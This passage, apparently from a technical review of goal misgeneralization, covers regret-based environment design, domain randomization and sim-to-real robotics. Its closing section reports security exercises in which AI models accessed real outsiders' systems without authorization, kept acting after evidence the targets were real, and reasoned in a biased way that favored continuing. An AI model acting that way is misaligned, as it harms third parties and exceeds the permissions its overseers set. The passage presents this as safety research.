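where $z$ is the condition that the change imposes on everyone, and $P(z)$ is the share of training cases in which it already held. The first two terms are B's observed advantage among those cases, which can't exceed $P(z)$. To rule out A, the observed advantage has to be larger than $1 - P(z)$, so this is possible only if the condition held in more than half of the training cases. For a condition that never occurred in training, such as a surplus of keys, the bound is −1, and the agent's behavior reveals nothing about its choice unless the observer makes further assumptions.

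Bellot and colleagues then weaken their own assumptions. A decision is predictable only if one of the two numbers in its row is above zero:

| What the observer assumes | Lowest possible advantage of B over A | Lowest possible advantage of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Known utility, correct beliefs about training | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The same, but beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The agent has a proxy utility, which is high in at least 90% of cases with a good outcome | −0.64 | −0.82 |
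| The agent has a proxy utility with no known relation to the outcome | −1 | −1 |

The third row is closest to the case of a proxy goal. The observer needs to know only how well the proxy and the intended outcome agreed in training, and the bound allows for any relation between them afterwards. But even knowing this leaves a wide range of possibilities, and if no relation is known, the behavior reveals nothing about the goal. The behavior is also uninformative if the agent learns that part of the environment has changed but the observer doesn't know how the agent thinks it changed.

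Observing the agent in several environments can narrow the range, as can knowing something about which variables affect which. Friedl and colleagues cite a theorem of Richens and Everitt that an agent that acts nearly optimally under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a nearly correct causal model of that environment. The theorem applies when the agent's decisions affect its utility but not the rest of the environment, and it takes the utility as given. It can therefore reduce uncertainty about what such an agent believes, but it doesn't settle which goal the agent would pursue under dynamics outside that range.

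## Varying the dynamics during training

An agent's behavior under one set of dynamics can't show which goal it has, so designers might train it under several, including some where the proxy fails. For the keys-and-chests agent, this means adding mazes with more keys than chests. But designers who don't know the proxy can't choose such environments deliberately, and if they generate environments at random, the useful ones may be rare. How rare they can be and still keep the agent from learning the proxy depends partly on whether training maximizes the average return or limits the worst-case regret.

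Abdel Sadek and colleagues model the problem as a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift. In training, a share $\alpha$ of the contexts are $C$-distinguishing, which means an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still lose more than $C$ of the intended return. In the other contexts, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses none of the intended return. In deployment, a larger share $\beta$ of the contexts are $C$-distinguishing. A move from mazes with scarce keys to mazes with plentiful keys roughly fits this model, with $\alpha$ near 0 and $\beta$ near 1.

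### What an average can hide

Ordinary training aims to maximize a policy's average return over the training contexts. It rarely reaches the exact maximum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider every policy whose average return is within some $\varepsilon$ of the best. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and prove that if $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy perfectly in every context and has average regret above $\beta C$ in deployment.

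The proof constructs the policy. Because the agent sees which context it is in, a single policy can behave differently in each one. In every distinguishing context, let it follow a behavior that is optimal for the proxy and loses more than $C$. Everywhere else, let it follow any behavior that is optimal for the proxy, which costs nothing there. If $L$ is its average loss in the distinguishing training contexts, its regret over the whole of training is

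$$G^{R}(\pi; \text{training}) = \alpha L \leq \alpha \leq \varepsilon$$

because no loss can exceed 1. In deployment, it loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of the contexts, so its average regret there is above $\beta C$.

Suppose 1% of the training contexts are distinguishing, and a policy that pursues the proxy goal loses 0.5 of a maximum return of 1 in each of them. Its average loss during training is then $0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.005$. If training stops once the policy is within 0.01 of the best average return, it can stop at this policy. If every context in deployment is distinguishing, the same policy loses 0.5 on average.

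The theorem shows that training for average return can produce a policy that pursues the proxy, but not how likely this is. Training could still succeed if it optimized the average precisely enough, because an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ limits the average loss in the distinguishing contexts to $\varepsilon/\alpha$. To keep that loss below 0.05 when 1% of the contexts are distinguishing, training has to get within 0.0005 of the best average return. If returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.1, just measuring an average that precisely takes about 40,000 episodes.

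### Training against the worst case

Training could instead minimize the highest regret that any distribution of contexts $\Lambda$ could produce:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{\Lambda}\; G^{R}(\pi; \Lambda)$$

This objective is called minimax expected regret. We can picture an adversary that chooses the contexts after seeing the policy. Its best strategy is to always choose the context where the agent's regret is highest, because an average can't exceed its largest term. In the example, it would choose only distinguishing contexts, and the agent would incur the full loss of 0.5, a hundred times the average loss. The adversary would do the same if only one context in a million were distinguishing.

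Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that every policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum also has an average return in deployment within $\varepsilon$ of the best, whatever $\beta$ is. Since the agent sees the context, some policy acts optimally in every context, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every context, and so on average over any mixture of contexts. The proof doesn't use the proxy, so designers don't need to know what it is. If the adversary is imperfect and finds only contexts whose regret is within $\eta$ of the highest, the guarantee weakens to $\varepsilon + \eta$.

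They also prove the converse, that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal under every possible distribution must be within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest worst-case regret. Any training method that protects against all shifts must therefore produce a policy whose worst-case regret is close to the lowest possible.

The two theorems use $\varepsilon$ for different requirements. Getting within 0.01 of the best average return is much easier than getting within 0.01 of the best return in every context. With a fixed budget, a training run might reach a small $\varepsilon$ for the average but only a large one for the worst case, so the comparison covers only what each objective permits.

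The adversary needs to look for high regret, not just a low return. In a maze where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy earns zero, so an adversary that minimized the return would choose such mazes, and the agent would learn nothing. The regret in these mazes is also zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret avoids them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried minimizing the return in their cheese mazes, about 80% of the mazes the adversary collected were unsolvable for most training distributions, compared with about 18% of the mazes their generator produced with cheese in the corner. The resulting agents failed even in ordinary mazes.

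### Three ways to choose training contexts

No practical method can search through all contexts after every update, so the experiments use approximations. The simplest is domain randomization, which repeatedly draws a batch of contexts from a fixed distribution, lets the agent act in them and updates the policy. It has no adversary, and the share of distinguishing contexts stays at $\alpha$ throughout. With batches of 256 mazes and a share of one in a thousand, about 77% of the batches contain no distinguishing maze.

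Unsupervised environment design replaces the fixed distribution with a program, called the teacher, that chooses contexts based on the agent's performance. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) treats domain randomization as the special case in which the teacher gives every context the same score. Regret-based methods use an estimate of the agent's regret as the score.

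Prioritized level replay keeps a buffer of high-scoring contexts. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) introduced a robust version that alternates at random between two kinds of round. In an exploring round, it draws new contexts from the original distribution, runs the agent in them without updating the policy, and adds the contexts with the highest estimated regret to the buffer. In a replay round, it draws contexts from the buffer, trains the agent on them and updates their scores. As the agent improves in a context, that context's score falls and other contexts replace it in the buffer.

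The original version also trained the agent on the newly drawn contexts. Jiang and colleagues showed that this weakens the guarantee. Suppose a share $p$ of training uses contexts that maximize regret and the rest uses random ones. If training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the teacher can do better by changing its own strategy, the agent's worst-case regret is within

$$2\,(B^{+} - B^{-})(1 - p)$$

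of the lowest possible, where $B^{+}$ and $B^{-}$ are the highest and lowest possible returns. With returns between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.1 if 5% of training is random and 1 if half of it is, which guarantees nothing. Discarding the random episodes reduces the bound to zero, so the agent becomes more robust, in theory, by learning from less data. No theorem guarantees that training reaches the equilibrium, however.

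After each replay round, ACCEL (Parker-Holder et al.) also makes small random changes to the contexts it has just used, such as adding or removing a wall. It then runs the agent in the edited versions and keeps those with high estimated regret. This works best if similar contexts have similar regret, because editing one difficult maze then produces many others.

That assumption can fail. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, give the example of a maze that contains a key and a locked door. In most random layouts, the agent can walk around the door and ignore the key. But if the door blocks the only path, the agent has to fetch the key first. Adding one wall can turn the first kind of maze into the second, which raises the regret of an agent that never learned to use keys from zero to the whole reward.

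### Estimating regret

To calculate regret, one has to know the best possible return. On their small grid, Abdel Sadek and colleagues could compute it. In a maze with ten keys and three chests, or the reverse, there are 21,600 orders in which an agent could use three keys to open three chests, and a program evaluated them all. Their exact estimate is

$$\hat G_{\text{exact}}(\pi; c) = \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi'; c) - \hat V_{\text{latest}}(\pi; c)$$

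where $\hat V_{\text{latest}}$ is the average return in the agent's latest attempts at context $c$. In larger environments such a calculation is rarely feasible, so they also tested an estimate that uses only samples:

$$\hat G_{\text{sampled}}(\pi; c) = \hat V_{\text{max}}(c) - \hat V_{\text{latest}}(\pi; c)$$

Here $\hat V_{\text{max}}$ is the highest return the agent has achieved in that context during training. If the agent has never done well there, the sampled estimate is too low.

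### Results with keys and chests

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of training mazes with ten keys and three chests from one in 100,000 to one in ten. The rest had three keys and ten chests. Each agent trained for 400 million steps. They then measured its average return in 256 mazes with plentiful keys.

Domain randomization failed until about 10% of the training mazes had plentiful keys. ACCEL with the exact estimate succeeded at every nonzero share tested, including one maze in 100,000. ACCEL with the sampled estimate did worse than domain randomization.

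The success at one in 100,000 is striking because the agent would hardly ever meet such a maze by chance. If each of the 256 parallel runs gets one new maze per round, ACCEL draws about three million random mazes during training, of which only about 30 have plentiful keys. Domain randomization also draws about 30, but it uses each one once and discards it. ACCEL can keep a maze for as long as the agent does badly in it, and fill the buffer with edited copies. In these experiments, the edits moved walls, keys, chests and the mouse but never changed the number of keys or chests, so every copy of a maze with plentiful keys also had plentiful keys.

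A run with either regret-based method took about 110 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with about 60 for domain randomization, because the agent also has to act in mazes it doesn't learn from.

Some evidence suggests that the failing agents were pursuing keys and hadn't simply become incompetent. They still did well in mazes with scarce keys, and the average number of keys they carried in the test mazes rose as their return fell. The number of keys carried isn't decisive, since an agent that has trouble finding chests will also carry its keys for longer. Agents that trained only on plentiful keys did worse in mazes where keys were scarce. Training therefore has to include both conditions, because replacing one with the other only changes which mazes are unfamiliar.

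Good average results also don't establish that an agent has low worst-case regret, which the theorem requires. In one of their cheese mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls fixed and tried the cheese in 122 positions. Agents trained with the more advanced methods found the cheese in more positions, but some agents kept missing it in certain positions.

### Why the sampled estimate misleads the teacher

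An example with invented numbers shows how the sampled estimate can make the teacher prefer the wrong mazes. Suppose each chest is worth one point and there is no discounting. In a maze with ten keys, the agent always spends so long collecting them that it opens only one chest before time runs out. In a maze with three keys, it usually opens three chests, the most it can, but sometimes opens only two.

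| Maze | Best possible | Best so far | Latest average | Exact regret | Sampled regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten keys, three chests | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Three keys, ten chests | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The teacher keeps the maze with ten keys when it uses exact regret but discards it when it uses sampled regret. In the sampled case, the agent fails in that maze so consistently that the agent appears to have nothing left to learn there.

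If the agent opened all three chests in even one episode, the best return so far would rise to 3 and the sampled regret to 2, which would correct the estimate. But such episodes are rare when chests are scarce. If the agent has a 20% chance of finding any given chest in time, independently of the others, it reaches all three in less than 1% of episodes. A mouse with the same chance of finding a single piece of cheese succeeds in one episode out of five. This may be why the sampled estimate worked better in the cheese mazes.

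ACCEL can make the error worse. If the teacher wrongly favors mazes with scarce keys, its edits produce more of them, and the share of mazes with plentiful keys may fall below what random sampling would provide. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly suggest that ACCEL's greater flexibility became a disadvantage because it let biased estimates distort the teacher's choice of levels more than in prioritized level replay.

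Better estimates are therefore an obvious target for further work. Mead and colleagues propose one that uses the critic's predictions of future reward. Suppose the agent's expected return at the start is $V(s_0)$ and it later reaches a state $s_t$ with a high expected return. If nothing in the environment is random, the best policy could take the same steps, so

$$G^{R}(\pi; c) \;\geq\; \max_{t}\Big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \cdots + \gamma^{t-1} r_{t-1} + \gamma^{t} V(s_t) \Big] - V(s_0)$$

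In practice, the critic's predictions stand in for the true values $V$, and the score is high when the agent does much worse than the critic predicted at some point along the way. Unlike an estimate based on the best return so far, this score doesn't require the agent ever to have succeeded fully. Mead and colleagues report that it outperforms the usual estimates. Combining it with a teacher that builds each maze piece by piece as the agent explores consistently outperforms existing methods, especially in larger environments.

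The method could suit the keys maze because a critic that had learned to count only keys would greatly overestimate the agent's reward in a maze with ten keys and three chests. The agent's poor result would then give that maze a high score. The same error that makes surplus keys attractive would therefore lead the teacher to favor mazes where they are useless. This is a conjecture, since Mead and colleagues studied how well agents solve unfamiliar mazes, not which goals they learn.

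Their method also gives a score of zero to any maze the agent has never solved, because a critic can overestimate the return possible in an unsolvable maze. This safeguard could backfire, since along with unsolvable mazes it would also remove any maze where a mouse has always gone to the corner and never found the cheese.

Another approach avoids regret altogether. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret requires the optimal policy, which is intractable to find in complex environments, and selects contexts by "learnability" instead. If the agent succeeds in a context with probability $p$, its learnability is

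$$p\,(1-p)$$

Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half of the time. Selecting tasks by learnability is a sensible way to find ones that are neither too easy nor too hard, but it looks less suitable for finding proxies. If a mouse always runs to the corner, its success rate $p$ is zero whenever the cheese is elsewhere, and so is the learnability. If it reaches the cheese by chance in 5% of its attempts, the learnability is only about 0.05.

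### Is there a safe share?

Langosco and colleagues had found a much lower figure in CoinRun, where the agent ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin. When they placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often in the test, and more randomization helped further. They didn't try smaller nonzero shares, so the minimum may be below 2%.

The size of the loss may explain the difference. An agent that misses the coin gets nothing, so ignoring randomly placed coins reduces the average reward by up to 2% when 2% of the coins are random. In the earlier example with ten keys and a discount factor of 0.999, collecting every key first reduced the return by only about 3%. Even if 10% of the mazes are like that, the average loss is 0.3%, so correcting the behavior would improve the average return less.

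The size of the loss can't be the whole explanation. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there also gets nothing if the cheese is elsewhere, yet domain randomization again needed such mazes to make up about 10% of training. The CoinRun agent may have learned faster because it ran into many coins by accident on its way to the right. The two studies also used different games and images.

In a third task, a dish marked the cheese's position in most mazes, and the proxy was to go to the dish. Domain randomization succeeded when the dish and cheese were apart in only 1% of training mazes. To make the agent more likely to learn the proxy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues had repeated the dish's position in six layers of the agent's input, while the cheese appeared in one. When the dish also had only one layer, all the methods were fairly robust even if few mazes separated the two. With more layers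 for the dish, domain randomization became much more likely to produce an agent that went to the dish, while the regret-based methods did about as well as before. The share of such mazes that training needs therefore depends on how easily the agent can perceive the proxy, which is not a factor in the theorems.

Longer training with domain randomization helped only a little. When 0.1% of the mazes separated the cheese from the dish, domain randomization gradually overcame the proxy after 200 million steps. When the share was lower, even 1.5 billion steps didn't make it as reliable as most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million.

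The kind of variation matters as well as the amount. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes where the cheese appeared at random within a region around one corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was elsewhere in almost every maze. By analogy, an agent trained in mazes with four keys and three chests might not learn what to do with ten keys. Collecting one surplus key adds a short detour at most, so the agent gains little by ignoring it.

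The timing of distinguishing contexts might matter too. An agent has high regret everywhere at the start of training, so these contexts stand out to the teacher only after the agent has learned the proxy and its regret has fallen in the ordinary contexts. The results of Brown and Young also suggest that an attraction to keys might outlast later training, so designers might do better to include distinguishing contexts from the start.

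### What the guarantee assumes

The training process must be able to produce contexts where the proxy fails. If no training maze has plentiful keys and the edits can't add keys, the teacher can't choose such a maze, however it estimates regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a version of ACCEL whose edits gave a maze ten keys and three chests half the time. With either estimate of regret, its buffer filled with distinguishing mazes even when the original distribution had none. But someone had to decide to let the edits change the number of keys. Designers don't need to identify the proxy, as long as their simulator can vary whatever makes it fail.

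The reward also has to be correct in those contexts. Designers tend to check a reward function in ordinary situations, so mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed in rare ones. Suppose a programming error gives a point for every key after the fifth. Nobody would notice in mazes with three keys, but a regret-based teacher could single out mazes with ten, where an agent that ignores the extra keys appears to have high regret, and train it to collect them. Under domain randomization, the agent would encounter the error only as often as such mazes occur by chance.

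Finally, the simple form of the guarantee requires that the agent can see the context. Suppose a reward of 1 lies behind the left door in one context and behind the right door in another. The agent has one try and can't tell which context it is in. Its best strategy against an adversary is to choose a door at random, which leaves a regret of 0.5 in each context no matter how long it trains.

The other contexts then lose their protection. If the agent hoards keys in a maze it can see perfectly well and loses 0.3, its worst-case regret is still 0.5, so the objective gives it no reason to stop. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the guarantee in deployment weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + g$, where

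$$g = \min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G^{R}(\pi; \Lambda) - \min_{\pi} G^{R}(\pi; \text{deployment})$$

In this example, $g$ is 0.5 if deployment consists only of the visible mazes. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) points out that training can also stall, because the adversary keeps choosing contexts in which the agent can't improve. One remedy is to first make the highest regret as low as possible, then do the same for the remaining contexts without raising that maximum. The agent in the example would still guess at the doors but would have to stop hoarding keys.

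Even with visible contexts, an adversary that maximizes regret can miss the most harmful behavior because, as Marklund and colleagues object, regret doesn't measure harm. Suppose the agent earns 5 in one context, where the best policy would earn 20 and having no agent would yield 0. In another context it earns 0, where the best policy would earn 10 and having no agent would yield 8. Regret is 15 in the first context and 10 in the second, so the adversary concentrates on the first, although the agent does good there and harm in the second. This mismatch matters when training stops early or some regret is unavoidable. If training brings regret close to zero everywhere, and the best policy does at least as well as having no agent, the agent can't do much harm in any context.

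### Asking for help

If designers can't produce the relevant contexts before deployment, the agent might recognize that it is in an unfamiliar situation and ask for help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite work by Trinh and colleagues on agents that can ask an expert for the best action but incur a penalty for asking. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 and following the proxy in an unfamiliar context loses 0.5. Asking is then worthwhile if the agent is right more than one time in ten when it judges a context unfamiliar, assuming the expert's advice prevents the whole loss.

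The difficulty is recognizing which kinds of unfamiliarity matter. A maze with new wall colors may differ more from the training images than a maze with ten ordinary keys does, even though only the keys change what the agent should do. An alarm that responds to new images could therefore go off in the harmless maze and miss the one with the keys. The agent that followed a misleading partner through the colored spheres would have needed a different alarm, since the spheres and the partner looked as they had in training. The first clear sign of the change was a penalty. An alarm that compared rewards with the critic's predictions could have responded to it, but only after the agent's first mistake. That is acceptable if the mistake loses one point, but not if it can't be undone, as when the agent fells the last tree.

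## From simulation to the physical world

A robot that learns by trial and error can break itself or hurt someone, so engineers often train its policy in a simulator first. Moving the policy to the robot changes the dynamics, because no simulator reproduces the physical world exactly.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) surveys the differences between simulation and reality. Real friction varies with how fast surfaces slide, and real materials bend and alternate between sticking and slipping. Simulators usually use simpler formulas to save computing time. Simulated motors typically respond at once, but on a robot the electronics and gears delay every command. A battery's voltage drops under load and with age, which limits how hard the motors can push. Parts also wear out, so a simulator that matches a new robot may not match it a year later.

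The survey separates the reality gap, which is the difference between the two environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in return for a particular policy:

$$\big|V^{R}(\pi;\, \text{simulator}) - V^{R}(\pi;\, \text{robot})\big|$$

A policy that performs well in both environments has a small performance gap even if the reality gap is large. The performance gap also differs from regret. If a robot covers less ground on sand than in its simulator, but no policy could cover more on sand, its policy has a performance gap and no regret.

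### Randomizing the physics

Engineers can train a model in many inaccurate simulators, rather than one accurate one, and hope that reality falls within their range. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects on a table, using simulated images with random textures, lights and camera positions. Its average error was about 1.5 cm on real photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. They randomized only the visual input, not the physics.

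Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, randomized the physics. Their robot arm had to push a puck to a target on a table. Each simulated episode used new values for 95 parameters, including the masses of the arm's parts, the friction of the puck and the delay between actions. They then ran the trained policies on a real arm:

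| Policy | Success in randomized simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized training, with memory | 91% | 89% |
| Randomized training, sees the last eight states and actions | 87% | 70% |
| Randomized training, no memory | 83% | 67% |
| No randomization, no memory | 51% | 0% |

Randomization clearly helped. The advantage of memory is less certain, because the researchers ran only 28 trials with it and 12 without. Randomizing the delay between actions mattered more than randomizing the puck's friction. The policy with memory succeeded in only 29% of real trials when training kept the delay fixed, compared with 48% when training kept the friction fixed.

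Someone still has to choose the ranges, a step that Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) automated at OpenAI in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. Their algorithm starts from a simulator calibrated to the real hand. It repeatedly sets one parameter to the edge of its current range, draws the others at random and measures the policy's average performance. It widens the range if the average is high enough and narrows it if the average is too low.

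The first comparison of policies used an easier task, turning a block to one target orientation after another, up to 50 times in a row. A policy trained with hand-picked ranges averaged 42.5 successes in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. With automatic ranges and the same training time, the averages were 40.5 and 13.3, and much longer training raised the real average to 32. On the Rubik's cube, the best policy used sensors inside the cube and completed two of ten full scrambles, which are as hard as solving the cube. It had trained on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

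In 2025, Aljalbout and colleagues still listed domain randomization among the most popular methods, but engineers now combine it with others. They tune the simulator to measurements from the robot, train networks to correct its remaining errors, and mix real data into training. After testing on the robot, they adjust the simulator and train again. Training in simulation has produced four-legged robots that cross rough terrain and drones that beat human racing champions. However, *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites evidence that a less detailed simulator can prepare a robot better for real-world navigation.

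### A robot that spins its wheels

These methods aim to keep a robot competent when the physics changes. A constructed example shows why that may not be enough. A wheeled robot earns reward for the distance it covers in 100 seconds. It trains on dry ground, where its wheels never slip, and learns to turn them as fast as possible. Suppose the ground speed $v$ depends on the speed $w$ of the wheel's rim as follows, with both in meters per second:

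$$v = w\,(1 - k\,w)$$

The number $k$ describes how quickly the wheels lose grip as they spin faster. It is 0 on dry ground and higher on slippery ground. The top wheel speed is 4 meters per second.

| Surface | $k$ | Distance at full wheel speed | Best wheel speed | Best distance | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry ground | 0 | 400 m | 4 | 400 m | 0% |
| Wet ground | 0.1 | 240 m | 4 | 240 m | 0% |
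| Ice | 0.2 | 80 m | 2.5 | 125 m | 36% |
| Wet ice | 0.25 | 0 m | 2 | 100 m | 100% |

On wet ground, the robot covers 160 m less than on dry ground, but full speed is still the best choice. The proxy and the intended reward separate only when $k$ exceeds 0.125, because the best wheel speed, $1/(2k)$, then falls below the top speed of 4. A drop in performance therefore doesn't reliably show that the proxy has failed.

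Randomization can miss the problem if the simulator's formula is too simple. Suppose the simulator assumes that slipping wastes a fixed share $f$ of the wheel's motion, so that $v = w(1-f)$. Engineers could vary $f$ from 0 to 0.9, and the distance at full speed would range from 400 m down to 40 m, but full speed would still be best at every value of $f$. The engineers would have to change the formula to penalize the proxy.

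Automatic ranges could also keep the robot away from ice, even if the simulator has the right formula. Suppose the range of $k$ widens as long as the robot covers at least 110 m at the edge of the range. A robot that always drives at full speed can do this up to a $k$ of about 0.18, so it never trains on ice. A robot that chose the best speed could do it up to about 0.23. The first robot might still learn to slow down near the edge of its range, where it already covers about 19% less distance at full speed than it could at the best speed. But if it doesn't, the algorithm excludes ice as too difficult, whereas a teacher that selected for high regret would choose it.

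### Friction the robot can't see

If the robot can't tell dry ground from ice, it must use one speed on both. At about 3.7 meters per second, it travels roughly 30 meters less than the best possible distance on each surface, and any other speed would increase the shortfall on one of them. If half of the runs are on ice and the robot maximizes its average distance, the best single speed is the full 4 meters per second. A robot whose goal is distance but that can't detect ice would then drive exactly like one whose goal is wheel speed, so wheels spinning on ice aren't enough to show that the goal is wrong.

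If the robot measures its position and remembers its recent positions and wheel speeds, it can detect when it is slipping. After two seconds at full speed, it will have moved 8 m on dry ground but only 1.6 m on ice. On ice, it can then slow to 2.5 m/s and cover about 124 m in total, almost as much as if it had known the surface from the start.

Peng and colleagues built this ability into their network without specifying which parameters it should estimate. One branch has a memory that receives the current state and the previous action at each step, so it can learn to summarize whatever matters about the physics. Akkaya and colleagues also gave their policy a memory. They hypothesized that if training environments are varied enough, a network can't memorize a solution for each one and has to learn to adapt during the episode. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a later method, rapid motor adaptation,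 which uses information available only in the simulator to train a network to infer a compact description of the dynamics.

The evidence doesn't always identify the hidden parameters. In an example from the same survey, a block resists a push because it is heavy, because the table is rough, or both. A 1 kg block with a friction coefficient of 0.4 and a 2 kg block with a coefficient of 0.2 both resist a slow, steady push with a force of about 3.9 newtons, so a robot arm can keep pushing either one this way without distinguishing between them. But if the arm lets go at half a meter per second, the first block slides about 3 cm and the second about 6 cm. An arm that has to let go of the block so that it stops on a target must first determine which block it has.

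With the same memory, the robot that values wheel speed can also work out after two seconds that it is on ice, but it has no reason to slow down, so it still covers only 80 m. Knowing about the ice could even shorten the distance it covers. If the lighter load lets the motors reach 4.8 m/s, a robot that notices this and speeds up covers only 19 m.

Training on ice with the reward for distance could correct the goal, because slowing down would then earn more reward. Memory lets the robot slow down on ice without also slowing down on dry ground. Training that varies friction can therefore both correct the goal and teach the robot to recognize the surface.

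Peng and colleagues' network has a similar division. The target position goes only to the branch without memory, because it carries no information about the physics. A better estimate of friction can change how the arm pushes the puck, but the experimenters specify where the puck should go. They also chose a new random target for each episode, so the policy couldn't do well by learning to push the puck to one fixed spot. When they taped a packet of chips under the puck to change how it slid, the arm still succeeded in 91% of trials. This is good evidence of competence under new dynamics, but the trials didn't test for a proxy, because nothing about the change favored a different target.

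### Failures on real robots

Most of the failures in these robot experiments look like capability failures. The arm trained without randomization never got the puck to its target in ten real trials. When Akkaya and colleagues reran an older block-turning policy after changing the hand and the simulator, its average fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0. The hand failed in these trials by dropping the block or running out of time, and nothing suggests that it was competently pursuing some other result.

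Other policies exploit errors in the simulator. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* cites work by Kadian and colleagues in which navigation policies learned shortcuts through space that a robot shouldn't be able to cross. The reward for reaching the destination can be correct, because the mistake is in the simulator's transition rule. A physical robot that tries such a shortcut may still be heading for the right place, but by a route that doesn't exist. It would look more like goal misgeneralization if the robot treated the shortcut as a goal in itself, for example by pressing against a wall when an open door offered a quick way through.

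Robots that learn their reward function from demonstrations can have a related problem. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop. The person means to keep liquids away from electronics, but the robot may learn to avoid laptops. The paper tests a remedy, in simulation and on a real robot arm, that uses a language model to infer the person's broader intent. However, the tests change the objects and layouts but not the dynamics, and the error is in the reward the robot infers, not in a policy trained on the right reward.

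None of these cases meets the tests for goal misgeneralization. In the wheel example, a researcher would first need to show that the robot can detect ice and hold a steady 2.5 meters per second, perhaps after a little further training. The researcher would then need to check that the robot still spins its wheels at full speed on ice, and rule out that it does so only from habit.

Robotics researchers rarely collect this kind of evidence. As Aljalbout and colleagues point out, a success rate doesn't show why a transfer failed. A robot that pursued a proxy on ice would lower the average, as would one with a faulty motor. The reward can also be hard to measure outside the simulator, because it may depend on information that a physical robot can't sense, such as exact collisions. Goal misgeneralization could therefore be more common on robots than the published cases suggest, but the cases here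 provide no estimate of how common it is.

### Models told they were in a simulation

A change from simulation to reality can also affect software that has no body. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It covers four incidents during security exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected. In all four incidents, models gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to outsiders.

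The models could use the same commands as in a simulated exercise, but a command that would have deleted an invented user's account could now delete a real one. In a fully simulated exercise, completing the task by any means and completing it without harming outsiders can earn the same reward, because there are no outsiders to harm. On the real internet, a model can complete the task while harming outsiders, so the two goals can require different actions. This resembles the move from dry ground to ice, except that the instructions also described the models' environment incorrectly.

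To find out what had influenced the models, Anthropic replayed parts of the transcripts with edited evidence. When replayed from a point where it had recognized a real company, an internal research model backed off 5.5% of the time. It always backed off when the researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the environment was real, and never did when they inserted one that the environment was simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. In replays, it kept engaging with the target about 69% of the time. Adding a notice to the target's system that denied access reduced this to about 23%, and adding a direct instruction reduced it to zero.

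Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers the most worrying case, changed its behavior less in response to evidence that its target was real. At one decision point, stronger evidence made it more likely to say that the target might be real, with the share of replays rising from about 11% to 88%. However, it acted outside its permitted environment about as often as before. It abandoned its original plan only when told unambiguously that the system was real, and it still looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of those replays.

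A mistaken belief doesn't fully explain this behavior. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, the model clearly judged the system to be real for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, which favored whatever let the model continue, and to recklessness in pursuing the task. It suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are uncertain, because many of their training environments are simulations.

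The incidents still don't cleanly test whether a model learned a proxy. In the keys-and-chests maze, researchers know the training reward, the proxy and the change that separates them. The models in the incidents had trained on many tasks, and Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning. The share of Mythos 5's training episodes with mild forms of this reasoning also fell from 3.4% early in training to 2.0% late on, whereas one would expect it to rise if training had rewarded it.

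The situation also pushed the models toward attacking. The instructions asked for a break-in and didn't state which systems were off limits, and in two incidents the intended target had become unreachable. One model tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task, it stopped at once in 90% of replays, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since the reminder. The drop could reflect a habit of carrying on as much as a goal.

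Anthropic has since expanded a kind of training that resembles adding ice to the simulator. It makes some tasks impossible for a legitimate reason and rewards the model only for accepting failure, rather than for completing the task by any means. A version of Mythos 5 with more of this training averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

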